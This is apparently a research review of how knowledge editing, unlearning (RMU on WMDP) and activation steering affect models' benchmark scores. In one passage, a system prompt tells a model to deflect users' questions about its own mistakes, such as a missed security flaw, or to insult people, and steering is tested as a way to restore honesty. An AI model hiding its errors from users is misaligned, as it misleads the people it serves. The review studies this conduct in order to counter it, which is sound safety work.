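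Whether a test asks for written or multiple-choice answers explains more of the pattern than model size does. InstructGPT, OpenLLaMA-3B and Llama all lost more on tests with written answers, while GPT-4's stable average came only from multiple-choice questions. It is less clear how much of the loss on written answers is a loss of ability, because preference training also changes how a model writes, and a wordier reply can lower an F1 score or break an instruction about length. Wording is unlikely to explain the whole loss, since InstructGPT trained with RLHF alone did much worse on SQuAD and translation even when solved examples showed it the expected form.

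## What have they shown about editing facts in a model or removing them?

Editing one fact usually leaves a model's scores on general tests almost unchanged. Hundreds of edits in a row can destroy them, although several methods tested in 2026 appear to avoid this. The best-known unlearning method, RMU, lowered overall MMLU scores by a point or two, but lowered them more in the subjects closest to the removed knowledge.

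### Why one edit does little and many do a lot

Most of the editing methods below change a matrix of weights, *W*, that works somewhat like a lookup table. When a model reads "The president of the United States is", one of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers called a key, *k*. It multiplies the key by *W* to get another list, the value *v*, which helps later layers produce a name. To edit the fact, the software searches for a new value, *v*′, that makes the model produce the new name. It then changes *W* so that the key leads to that value. In the simplest version, which Liu and colleagues analyse in their study of long editing sequences, the change is

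change in *W* = (*v*′ − *v*) *k*ᵀ / ‖*k*‖²

where ‖*k*‖ is the length of the key. For another prompt, with key *m*, the layer's output then changes by

(*v*′ − *v*) × (*k* · *m*) / ‖*k*‖²

The product *k* · *m* is large only if the two keys point in similar directions. A question about photosynthesis has a very different key from one about the president, so the edit barely affects it. Practical methods also adjust the formula so that the edit affects the keys of ordinary text as little as possible.

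After hundreds of edits, these small disturbances add up. They can also grow, because the edits make the matrix larger. Liu and colleagues measure its size by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. With the simple formula, an edit changes the squared norm by

(‖*v*′‖² − ‖*v*‖²) / ‖*k*‖²

In the experiments, the software produced larger new values when the matrix had a larger norm, and those values increased the norm further. Each edit therefore multiplied the squared norm by roughly the same factor. If that factor were 1.001, the squared norm would be 11% larger after 100 edits, 2.7 times as large after 1,000 and almost 150 times as large after 5,000. The later layers would then receive larger outputs than they did in training.

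Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in the model's activations on 1,000 prompts unrelated to the edits. After 100 edits with MEMIT, a widely used method, the activations had shifted away from the original model's, and after 500 they had shifted much further.

### Collapse after one edit, or a few dozen

A single edit can ruin a model. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested four methods on CounterFact, a collection of more than 20,000 false facts for testing editing methods, such as "IBM created Minecraft", applying each edit to a fresh copy of the original model. With one method, ROME, 85 of the edits ruined GPT-J, 77 ruined GPT-2-XL and 21 ruined Llama-2-7B. That is fewer than one edit in 200 for each model, so an average over all the edits would hardly show the damage.

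In the worst case for Llama-2-7B, one edit lowered accuracy from 78% to 51% on PIQA, which has two options per question, and from 68% to almost zero on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. In the harmful edits to the two GPT models, the subject was usually a single common word at the start of the prompt. For Llama-2-7B, it was usually a name ending in a full stop, such as "Joe Garagiola Sr." The worst edit changed the weights far more than a harmless one did.

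Yang and colleagues then collected the 107 facts that had ruined at least one model when edited, and applied these hard edits in sequence. For comparison, they did the same with 107 ordinary facts. Nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 of the hard edits. The table shows Llama-2-7B after all 107 edits, with MMLU scores covering only four of the 57 subjects. MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes.

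| Method and facts | Perplexity | PIQA | MMLU, 4 subjects | Lambada | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.3 | 78.5 | 36.9 | 68.1 | 20.4 |
| ROME, ordinary | 37.5 | 78.0 | 36.8 | 67.3 | 18.9 |
| MEMIT, ordinary | 99.8 | 70.7 | 28.3 | 49.2 | 6.9 |
| MEND, ordinary | 44,600 | 51.6 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME, hard | 119 billion | 54.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT, hard | 68,500 | 52.6 | 24.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
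| Guessing | | 50.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

ROME did almost no damage when editing ordinary facts and total damage when editing hard ones, so the number of edits alone does not predict the damage. MEMIT on GPT-2-XL was one of the exceptions to the collapse. It left the model nearly intact after editing the hard facts, but only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. A method that changes little will do little damage, so a damage check on an edited model is informative only alongside the share of edits that worked.

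### Perplexity as a warning sign

Running several tests after every edit would take far too long. Yang and colleagues suggest checking perplexity first, which measures how much ordinary text surprises the model. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

perplexity = exp(−(sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens) / *N*)

A perplexity of 37 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 37 equally likely ones. Perplexity can be calculated from a set of sentences, without questions or an answer key. For the team's search for harmful edits, 50 sentences were enough.

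To see whether perplexity tracks ability, the team edited each model to produce 23 versions, with perplexities from normal to about 50,000. Test scores generally fell as perplexity rose. The usual check for side effects of editing, known as locality, was less reliable. It tests whether the model still gives its old answers to a few unrelated questions. One edit to GPT-2-XL passed this check perfectly, even though it raised perplexity from 68 to 6,275 and lowered PIQA accuracy from 71% to 55%. Another edit failed the check completely but left perplexity and PIQA accuracy unchanged.

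Yang and colleagues count a model as collapsed when its perplexity exceeds 1,000, but a model can be seriously damaged below that threshold. After MEMIT was used to edit ordinary facts in Llama-2-7B, the model's perplexity reached only 100, but it had lost nearly three quarters of its above-chance score on the four MMLU subjects and two thirds of its SQuAD score. Researchers should therefore compare the edited model's perplexity with the original's and run the full tests after any clear rise.

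Perplexity can stay stable even when a model has become worse at a narrow subject such as college chemistry, because a small sample of ordinary sentences contains little about that subject. Perplexity is harder to interpret after preference training, since it can rise simply because the model now writes like an assistant. It works best for checking edits, which are not supposed to change how a model writes.

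### The number of edits, model size and instruction tuning

In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on MMLU, school mathematics, common sense, reading and a collection of hard reasoning tasks. Most methods left Llama-2-7B's scores roughly unchanged for up to about 20 edits. The KN method ruined the model in fewer than ten edits, while PMET did little harm even after hundreds. Editing damaged the different abilities fairly evenly. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every prompt with random characters or nothing.

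Models trained to follow instructions generally declined more slowly than their base models. Li and colleagues also conclude that editing damages larger models less, but their evidence is mixed. When they edited Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the larger models declined more slowly with ROME, but size made no clear difference with MEMIT.

The two 2024 studies seem to disagree about ROME, which damaged Llama-2-7B after a few dozen edits in one study but did no harm after 107 ordinary edits in the other. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues had removed the hard facts from their ordinary sequence. About one in 200 CounterFact facts is hard, so a random sequence of 100 facts has roughly a 40% chance of containing at least one. Different settings could also explain the results.

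Neither team was promoting its own editing method, so their results are more independent than those of most later studies. But researchers have since improved on the methods and models the two teams tested.

### Longer sequences in 2026

Researchers developing new methods now often plot general test scores against the number of edits. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced a simple way to stop the weights from growing. Before each edit, their method rescales the new value to a length typical of edits to the original model. They added this step to an existing method, AlphaEdit, and applied 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B one after another. Scores on most of the five GLUE tasks stayed stable throughout, but the score on MRPC, the paraphrase task, declined noticeably. Single edits succeeded about as often with the rescaling as without it, which suggests that it doesn't work by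 weakening the edits.

In *More Edits, More Stable* (May 2026), Ma, Chen and colleagues examined a different way to keep edits on a constant scale. Some editors calculate a gradient for each edit, which indicates how the layer's output should change. They subtract the running mean of these gradients from each new one and divide by the running standard deviation. Three methods that do this, UltraEdit, RLEdit and the team's own StableEdit, largely kept their scores on five GLUE tasks over 30,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while the other methods' scores fell rapidly.

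With this normalization, earlier edits helped later ones succeed because, Ma and colleagues explain, each edit improves the estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Their analysis also predicts that unrelated edits will change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions and so interfere little with each other. The directions they measured in GPT-J fit this prediction.

One of their results shows again why editing success has to be reported alongside damage. When they removed the normalization from StableEdit and made 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, the model gave the intended new answers 39.13% of the time, compared with 39.14% for the unedited model. The scores for rephrased and unrelated questions were also almost identical to the unedited model's. The method had apparently changed almost nothing, although the researchers call the result a dramatic collapse. It would therefore have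 done very well on a damage check.

Similar numbers of edits can also involve very different numbers of changes to the weights. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, AlphaEdit gave the intended answer 22% of the time in the February study and 86% in the May study, with close variants of the same model and 19,000 to 20,000 edits. Much of the difference is probably because the February team changed the weights after every fact, while the May team grouped 100 facts into each change and so made about 200 changes. If the GLUE results in the May study also come from groups of 100, its 30,000 edits amount to 300 changes to the weights.

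### ManiEdit and scores near zero

In *ManiEdit* (September 2026), Liu, Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the February study's, tested edits that teach a model whole passages of text. They made 500 such edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one at a time, and measured accuracy on six tests after every 100 edits. The table compares their method with two others, AnyEdit and RECT.

| Test | Original | ManiEdit, 500 edits | AnyEdit, 100 edits | RECT, 100 edits |
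|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| CoLA | 83.6 | 82.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| MRPC | 76.5 | 76.5 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| RTE | 81.2 | 81.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MNLI | 82.8 | 77.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 70.4 | 64.9 | 9.5 | 9.3 |

ManiEdit did far better than competing methods, but its results varied by test. The main text plots SST-2, CoLA and MRPC, where accuracy stayed within one or two points of the original. The losses of about 5.5 points on MMLU and MNLI appear in an appendix, which still describes the scores as near-original. On both tests, the model lost more than a tenth of its above-chance score. If the team ran all of MMLU, the loss there is far too large to be luck. The small gain on RTE would be only two more correct answers on the 277-item development set.

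The rivals' scores are too low to be explained by lost knowledge alone. RTE has two labels, so even a model that always answered "entailment" would get about half the items right. A score of zero therefore points to format failure. The 9% on MMLU would fit a model that guesses and gives a readable answer only about 37% of the time. It would also fit a model that gives a readable answer only 13% of the time but gets 70% of those right. The score alone doesn't show which is the case, but letter scoring could help.

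A collapsed model's score depends heavily on the scoring method. Yang and colleagues' collapsed models scored close to chance on multiple-choice tests under likelihood scoring, which always picks an option. The same broken model could therefore score 25% on MMLU in one study and less than 10% in another with a different scoring method.

The GLUE scores in the February and May studies could have another explanation. Those teams reported F1, which is also zero on a two-label task if a model always gives the negative answer. In any of these cases the model is unusable in practice, so the collapse is real, but we don't know how much of the model's knowledge survived.

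All three 2026 teams tested their own methods against rivals they had set up themselves, which tends to favour the new method even when nobody intends it. Liu and colleagues mostly used the rivals' default settings and report a single run of each. They also tested RECT on long passages, although it is an addition to methods for short facts. The finding that many older methods fail in long sequences is better supported, because several teams have reached it independently. An outside team would need to confirm that the newest methods preserve general ability as well as their developers report.

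### Forget tests and retain tests

Unlearning needs both a forget test, which covers the knowledge the developer wants to remove, and a retain test, which covers what the model should keep. Unlearning, unlike editing, doesn't teach the model a replacement answer, so the usual target on a multiple-choice forget test is chance accuracy.

Both tests are needed, because a model that can no longer read will score at chance on the forget test, and an unchanged model will show no loss on the retain test. Success means a large fall on the forget test and almost none on the retain test. The retain test is more demanding when its questions are closer to the removed knowledge. If a developer removes knowledge of dangerous viruses, it is easy to keep the model's knowledge of contract law but much harder to keep its knowledge of how vaccines work.

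*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used forget test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It contains 3,668 four-option questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, because publishing the dangerous material itself would be risky.

The same paper introduced RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. RMU trains the model on two kinds of text. On text about the hazardous subject, it pushes the activations in one layer toward a fixed random direction, which leaves later layers little to work with. On ordinary text, it keeps the activations close to those of the original model. The training minimizes

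‖*a*(hazardous text) − *c* *u*‖² + α ‖*a*(ordinary text) − *a*₀(ordinary text)‖²

Here *a* stands for the activations of the model being trained and *a*₀ for those of the original model. The random direction is *u*, and *c* sets how far the activations move along it. A larger α gives more weight to preserving the model's behaviour on ordinary text.

The WMDP paper applied RMU to the biology and computer security material and used MMLU to test whether the models kept their other knowledge. The table gives the accuracy of two open models before and after RMU.

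| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |

The forget scores fell most of the way to 25%, while the MMLU score fell by one or two points. Three earlier unlearning methods the team tried on Zephyr-7B lowered its MMLU score by roughly 7 to 17 points and removed less of the hazardous knowledge.

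### Losses in neighbouring subjects

The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but accuracy fell more in some subjects. The WMDP team looked separately at four subjects related to the removed material. Accuracy held up well on college biology and college computer science but fell considerably on virology and computer security. The MMLU questions in these subjects are mostly introductory, so RMU had removed harmless knowledge along with the hazardous. The team concluded that future methods would need to be more precise.

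RMU's training objective makes such losses likely. The ordinary text it used came from Wikipedia articles on many subjects, and few of those articles discuss viruses. The second part of the formula therefore protects general language well but gives little specific protection to elementary virology, which shares many words with the hazardous text.

This can't be seen in the overall micro-averaged score because virology has only 166 questions and computer security only 100. Even a 30-point fall in both would lower the overall score by less than 0.6 points.

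Reporting the subjects separately solves this, but scores on single subjects are noisy. College biology, for example, has 144 questions. If 8% of answers flip, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if it is at least 6.6 points. Pooling a group of related subjects, chosen before running the test, reduces the noise. To test a model after biological unlearning, the group could include high school and college biology, anatomy, medical genetics, clinical knowledge and college medicine. Together they have 1,127 questions, enough to detect a loss of about 2.4 points under the same assumptions. A second group of distant subjects, such as history and law, would show whether the damage extends beyond biology.

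Virology fits neither group well, because some loss of accuracy there may be intended and its answer key is unreliable. The best approach is to report it separately and read the questions where the model's answers changed.

### OpenBookQA as a distant retain test

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter books. They trained a copy of the model further on the books to find which words depended on knowing the books. They then trained the original model to predict generic words in those places, such as an ordinary name instead of a character's. They checked for damage with OpenBookQA and several other tests of common sense, science and reading.

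OpenBookQA accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.8%, a net loss of five correct answers on the 500 test questions, which could easily be luck. The result is also weak evidence that the model was unharmed. The model started less than nine points above chance, so losing half of its measurable ability on OpenBookQA would have lowered its score by only about four points. The low starting score probably reflects the scoring method, since full-text scoring without length correction often gives low results on this test.

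OpenBookQA's questions about metals and weather show whether training on altered novels has harmed the model broadly, but they don't test the other knowledge it is most likely to have lost, such as other fantasy novels, British boarding schools or the actors in the films.

### Retain tests closer to the target

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model made to forget some facts retains others, from closely related facts to general knowledge. The team invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. The models then have to forget some of these authors and are tested on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. Because the invented authors are fictional, the researchers know exactly where the model learned about them and can compare the result with a model that never saw the authors to be forgotten. But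 isolated facts about invented people are probably easier to separate than the facts of virology, which depend on each other.

Even a retain test on a suitable subject can miss a loss that appears only with certain words. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (2024), Thaker, Hu and colleagues tested models that had unlearned hazardous biology on ordinary MMLU questions, but replaced one wrong option with a term from the forgotten subject. Accuracy dropped sharply, even though the correct answer was still there and the new option was no more plausible than the old one.

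*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) reports the same weakness more generally. A single word from the forgotten material can make an unlearned model fail on a question about something it was supposed to keep. This fits the way RMU works, since it trains the model to scramble its activations on such words, whatever the question is about. To fix this, the paper adds small random disturbances to the activations on ordinary text during unlearning, so that the model learns to tolerate them.

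A standard MMLU run would rarely reveal this problem, because few of its questions contain the relevant words. Users may encounter it more often, for example when a student mentions a virus in a history question or a nurse names one when asking about hygiene. A researcher can test for this by asking both the original and the unlearned model the same retain questions twice, once as written and once with a harmless mention of the forgotten subject. If the added words lower only the unlearned model's score, the unlearning has damaged knowledge that seemed intact on the ordinary retain test.

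## What have they shown about steering a model's activations?

In studies from 2026, steering sometimes left a model's MMLU score almost unchanged and sometimes reduced it to chance. Much of the difference comes from how strongly the researchers steered, whether the method also altered harmless text, and how they scored the answers. There is much less evidence on RACE, OpenBookQA and GLUE than on MMLU.

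### From contrasting examples to a steered model

Researchers begin with examples that differ mainly in the behaviour they want to change. For their honesty direction, Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios in which the model has made a mistake at work, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts, which are instructions placed before the conversation. The prompts differ only at the end, where the model is told either to report truthfully or to deflect. The model answers under both.

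The researchers then record the activations at one layer for each answer and look for a direction that separates the two sets. The simplest method subtracts one average from the other:

direction = mean activation for honest answers − mean activation for dishonest answers

Herbster and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart. On Llama-3.3-70B, the classifier gave nearly the same direction, but it also supplied the boundary that target steering and mirror steering need.

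Uniform steering ignores the boundary. At the chosen layer, it replaces every activation *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *v* is the direction and α is the strength. Herbster and colleagues scaled *v* so that a strength of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between honest and dishonest answers.

Nobody knows the best layer or strength in advance, so researchers try many. Herbster and colleagues tried all 80 layers of Llama at several strengths and had another model rate the answers. They picked the settings that changed the behaviour most while keeping the text at least 90% as coherent as the original model's. They didn't use general tests to choose the settings, and coherence was a poor substitute. Target steering toward honesty met the coherence requirement, scoring 87 out of 100 compared with 95 for the original model, but the same setting lowered the MMLU score by 16 points.

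For a damage check, the researcher runs the general tests at each strength, with a strength of zero giving the original model's score.

### Why one strength is not enough

Steering does no damage when it is weak enough, but can ruin a model as its strength increases. Readers can therefore learn little about a steering method from a test at a single strength unless the researcher also reports how much the behaviour changed.

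Herbster and colleagues' experiment on toxicity shows that the behaviour score can be misleading by itself. They gave Llama a system prompt telling it to insult people, then steered it away from insults. To check for damage, they used AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares two replies to the same request. If steering does no damage, the steered model should win about 50% of comparisons with the unsteered model. Under uniform steering, it won 37% at strength 1, 6% at strength 3 and 1% at strength 4.

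At a strength of 3, uniform steering raised the score for non-toxic replies from 19.6 to 85.0 out of 100, close to the 89.2 that the model reached with a harmless system prompt. However, the steered model's replies lost almost every comparison. Mirror steering raised the score a little less, to 79.0, and its win rate stayed between 49% and 53% at every strength. The team measured toxicity at layer 26 and the win rate at layer 29, so the two sets of numbers come from slightly different setups, but the difference between the methods is very large.

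A strength curve plots the behaviour gained against the ability lost, with one point for each steering strength. Researchers can then compare two methods at the same gain rather than at the same strength, because a strength of 4 means something different in each method.

The results on MASK, the honesty test, give one point on each method's curve for Llama. Uniform steering brought honesty to 77.1% and lowered MMLU by about 13 points. Mirror steering came within two points of that honesty score and lowered MMLU by only about three points, so it is clearly the better choice. Target steering raised honesty more than mirror steering did, but it also lowered MMLU more. The mirror result already comes from the highest strength tested, so higher strengths would have to be tested to find out whether mirror steering could match target steering's honesty with a smaller loss on MMLU.

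Ding and colleagues also tested each steering method at only one calibrated strength, so a weaker setting might have avoided the 20-point loss they found on RACE.

### A mild case and a severe one

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, steered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They made directions for five kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, using about 200 short scenarios for each. They expressed the steering strength relative to the size of the model's activations, which makes strengths easier to compare across models.

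In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and moral concern, answers to a moral questionnaire shifted roughly in proportion to the steering strength. Yu and colleagues report that general capability, measured with MMLU, held up at ratios of up to 0.20 in either direction. Steering can therefore have a measurable effect without doing much damage. However, they calculated the questionnaire ratings from the model's probabilities, so even weak steering could change them. Making a model confess to a mistake it has been told to hide may take much stronger steering.

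Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, found far more damage with Auto Steer, a tool from the company Goodfire. Auto Steer uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into many features, ideally with recognisable meanings. A user types a request such as "be funny", and the tool generates contrasting examples, finds the features that distinguish them and calculates how much to change each.

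The team tried 14 requests on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It used 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject, and had the models reason in writing. Another model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how well it showed the requested behaviour. The table gives the averages over all 14 requests.

| Method | Behaviour, 8B | MMLU, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | MMLU, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
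| No request | 2.78 | 64.1% | 3.09 | 85.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 2.98 | 66.2% | 3.11 | 86.9% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 46.3% | 3.57 | 73.4% |
| Both | 3.86 | 52.9% | 3.33 | 79.0% |

Combining the prompt with Auto Steer did less damage than Auto Steer alone on both the 8B and 70B models. It changed the behaviour more on the 8B model but less on the 70B model.

Accuracy varied widely between requests, which the averages don't show. When Auto Steer made the 8B model "educational and accessible", accuracy fell from 66.1% to 24.7%, about what guessing would give. When it made the model concise or diplomatic, accuracy was 60.8%, only a few points below the unsteered average. An educational model should still be able to answer exam questions, and the same request did no comparable harm when it was part of the prompt. Sprejer and colleagues therefore attribute most of the damage to the way Auto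 Steer changes the activations, not to the requested behaviour.

The 24.7% does not show that the model lost its academic knowledge, because the team counted any answer without the required tag as wrong. The educational answers also averaged only 1.7 out of 5 for coherence, so many of them may have been unreadable.

Sprejer and colleagues argue that steering disrupts a model's reasoning as well as its writing. In their results, the least coherent answers were right 30–35% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the most coherent. But incoherent answers were also more likely to lack the tag, so the scoring rule alone would produce part of this pattern.

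They also tested only one strength, the vendor's default. They acknowledge that a lower strength might do less harm and that the default may explain why the smaller model was harmed more. Their result is a good warning about using the tool as supplied, but it doesn't show how much harm is unavoidable with feature steering.

### When steering changes harmless text

Herbster and colleagues' results on Llama-3.3-70B lie between these extremes. The behaviour scores in the next table run from 0 to 100 and come from conversations in which the system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive.

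| Goal | Method | Strength | Behaviour score | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | None | 0 | 24 | 82.2% |
| Honesty | Uniform | 4 | 75 | About 69% |
| Honesty | Target | 36 | 77 | 65.8% |
| Honesty | Mirror | 4 | 62 | 78.9% |
| Compassion | None | 0 | 25 | 82.2% |
| Compassion | Uniform | 2 | 78 | About 75% |
| Compassion | Target | 24 | 75 | 78.3% |
| Compassion | Mirror | 3 | 71 | 82.1% |

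For honesty, target steering did the most damage. The team attributes this to the over-correction described earlier, in which ordinary text falls on the dishonest side of Llama's boundary.

The formulas show why this hurts target steering more than mirror steering. Let *p* be an activation's position along the honesty direction and *m* the boundary. If *p* is below *m*, the two methods move the activation by

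target steering: *s* − *p*

mirror steering: 2α(*m* − *p*)

The target, *s*, is the average position of honest answers plus α standard deviations, where α is the strength (for example, 36).

Suppose the boundary is at 0 and the target is at 10. An activation from a chemistry question is just on the wrong side, at −0.1, and one from a deliberate lie is at −2. Target steering moves the chemistry activation nearly as far as the lie activation, by 10.1 compared with 12. Mirror steering at a strength of 4 moves the chemistry activation by 0.8 and the lie activation by 16.

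Qwen3.6-27B did not have this problem. Target steering at the same strength raised its MASK honesty from 63.2% to 78.4% and changed its MMLU score by no more than about 0.6 points. This supports the team's explanation and shows that a steering method can be safe on one model and harmful on another. A direct test would be to move Llama's boundary so that ordinary text falls on the honest side and check whether the MMLU loss disappears.

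Researchers can check for this problem before running any benchmark by passing ordinary text through the model and measuring how many activations the method would change, and by how much. If it would change many of them by a large amount, scores on general tests will probably fall. This check would not help with uniform steering, which changes every activation by design.

Size alone does not explain which models steering damages. The 70B Llama did better than the 8B one under Auto Steer, but it lost far more than the smaller Qwen model under target steering.

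### Which tokens the method steers

Herbster and colleagues compared steering every token, including those in the prompt, with steering only the tokens the model generates. Target steering raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 77 when applied to every token, but only to 42 when applied to the generated tokens alone. The other two methods also worked much better on all tokens, as did all three on Qwen. The team suggests that steering the prompt weakens its malicious instructions before the model starts to answer.

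Steering the prompt of an MMLU item also changes how the model processes the question, so it may do more damage. Herbster and colleagues ran MMLU only with every token steered. The losses they measured are real effects of that method, but they don't show how far scores would fall if the prompt were left unsteered.

Letter scoring can be useless for detecting damage when only the generated tokens are steered. The program reads the letter probabilities before the model generates anything, so if steering starts with the first generated token, those probabilities are the same as the original model's. The MMLU score then won't change at any steering strength, even one that turns the model's writing into nonsense. The same applies to RACE questions or GLUE labels scored this way.

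When the full text of each option is scored, the result depends on whether the software treats the option as part of the prompt or as generated text. When the model writes out its reasoning, the steering acts on all of it, and an early mistake can affect everything after it. Sprejer and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning, which may be one reason they found such large losses.

Yu and colleagues steered only the final token of the input. This can affect letter scoring, because the letter probabilities come from that token. But the model processed the rest of the question normally, and the later layers can still use that information, which may have helped keep the MMLU score stable.

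A damage check should therefore steer the same tokens that the method will steer in use. If the method will steer only generated tokens, the test must have the model write its answers.

### SteerScope's comparison of 23 methods

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues (not the team that studied collapse after model editing) published SteerScope, a set of 15 measures for evaluating steering. They applied it to 23 methods on two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen of the methods steer activations. The other four were included for comparison; two use prompts and two change the model's weights.

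The goal was to make the model express a given concept in its answers. Each of the 500 concepts had 72 pairs of training responses, with one response in each pair expressing the concept and the other avoiding it. GPT-4o-mini scored each steered answer from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept.

Eleven of the 15 measures test for side effects. They include MMLU, SuperGLUE, easy mathematics problems, instruction following, fluency, social bias and whether an answer addresses the question. Of the other four, one measures how strongly the concept appears in the output, one measures how well steering works in other languages, and two measure how much steering depends on the training data.

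For each side-effect measure on which higher is better, Yang and colleagues calculate

normalised loss = (original score − steered score) / range of the scale

They reverse the subtraction when a lower score is better. The composite side effect is the plain average of the eleven losses, so a value of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of each scale.

Like any average across tests, this one can hide a large drop on a single test. If MMLU accuracy fell by 22 points and nothing else changed, the composite would be only 0.02. The composite is useful for comparing methods broadly, but a researcher worried about lost knowledge should look at MMLU separately.

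SteerScope used 20 MMLU questions per concept, or 10,000 answers for most methods at each strength. The average over all concepts is therefore fairly precise, but the standard error for a single concept is about 10 points. The results can show that a method usually does little damage, but not that it is safe for a particular concept. SteerScope scores MMLU and SuperGLUE from the probabilities of the possible answers, so format failures would show up only in the tests with written answers.

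### Steering compared with prompting

The main comparison is with a prompt that asks for the concept, using a short instruction written by a language model for each concept and placed before the question. On both Gemma models, any steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than this prompt also had a larger composite side effect.

Some steering methods expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did. One of these, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Steering may still be worthwhile for someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce and can accept the side effects.

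Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights to test whether the result depended on weighting every measure equally. In more than 99.8% of the sets, no other method beat the prompt on both concept expression and side effects. That share fell to 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger when they put most of the weight on a few measures. A user who cares about only one or two abilities is therefore more likely to find a method that beats the prompt on both. All these percentages come from the same measurements, so they don't show how prompting would compare on other models.

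Sprejer and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, since putting the request in the prompt did not lower MMLU accuracy. But in both studies, no other instruction contradicted the prompt. Herbster and colleagues tried to restore honesty in a model whose system prompt told it to deceive, and adding a second prompt might work less well in that case.

Steering methods that learn from training text generally had better trade-offs than methods that calculate a direction from activations, such as the difference of averages. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because training provides feedback on a method's effects, whereas calculating a direction does not directly limit what else changes.

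The ranking of the methods also depended on which side effect was measured. On the larger model, the methods ranked similarly on most side effects, but not on how often the model refused harmless requests. On the smaller model, the rankings agreed for some side effects and not for others. The team's tentative explanation is that the small model already failed many of the harder problems, so its scores on them had little room to fall. A method that does well on MMLU may therefore do worse on SuperGLUE, and testing only one of them could change which method a researcher chooses.

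Some weak steering settings raised the smaller model's MMLU score. When the researchers reversed the direction, these gains disappeared or became losses, so not just any small disturbance would have produced them. A researcher who tested only weak steering could conclude that it improves the model, although stronger steering in the same direction might harm it.

### Larger side effects in other languages

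Yang and colleagues used English prompts to choose one steering strength for each method, then used the same strength in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so the results do not just reflect Gemma's weaker performance in some languages.

Outside English, most methods still produced the concept, but with more side effects. On the smaller model, 13 methods worked well enough in English to compare. Relevance to the question fell more outside English than in English for 11 of them, and fluency fell more for nine. On the larger model, relevance fell more for 14 of 15 methods and fluency fell more for ten.

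HyperSteer, for example, uses a second network to generate the steering direction. On the smaller model, it raised the concept score by 0.79 in English and by an average of 0.80 in the other languages. But relevance, on a two-point scale, fell by 0.34 in English and 0.72 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.16 and 0.45. Someone who checked only the concept score would think the method worked equally well in every language.

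The team did not run MMLU or SuperGLUE in the other languages, so it is unclear whether steering also damages knowledge more in those languages. Running translated versions of the general tests at the same steering strength would help answer this.

### How far SteerScope's results apply

Both models are small and belong to the Gemma-2 family, released in 2024. Their ranking may not carry over to other models, because Herbster and colleagues found that the same method caused a 16-point loss on one model and almost none on another.

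Most of the steering methods also acted only at layer 20, which is about 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Herbster and colleagues found that their methods worked best 29–40% of the way through Llama and about halfway through Qwen. Some methods in SteerScope might have had better trade-offs at another layer, particularly on the smaller model. A-PSR acted at every layer, which may partly explain its lead over the single-layer methods.

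The side effects also depend on the goal of the steering. Bringing an unrelated concept into an answer tends to make the answer less relevant, even if the model has lost no ability, so part of the composite side effect comes from the model doing what the researchers asked. Steering toward honesty need not make answers less relevant, so the trade-offs for safety-related behaviour could be quite different.

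## What damage do these tests miss?

A modified model can keep its scores on RACE, OpenBookQA, MMLU and GLUE and still be worse to use. It may recognise a correct answer but no longer write it unaided, or be less sure of answers that used to be easy. It may remember the test questions from its training. It may also have lost an ability that none of the four tests measures.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

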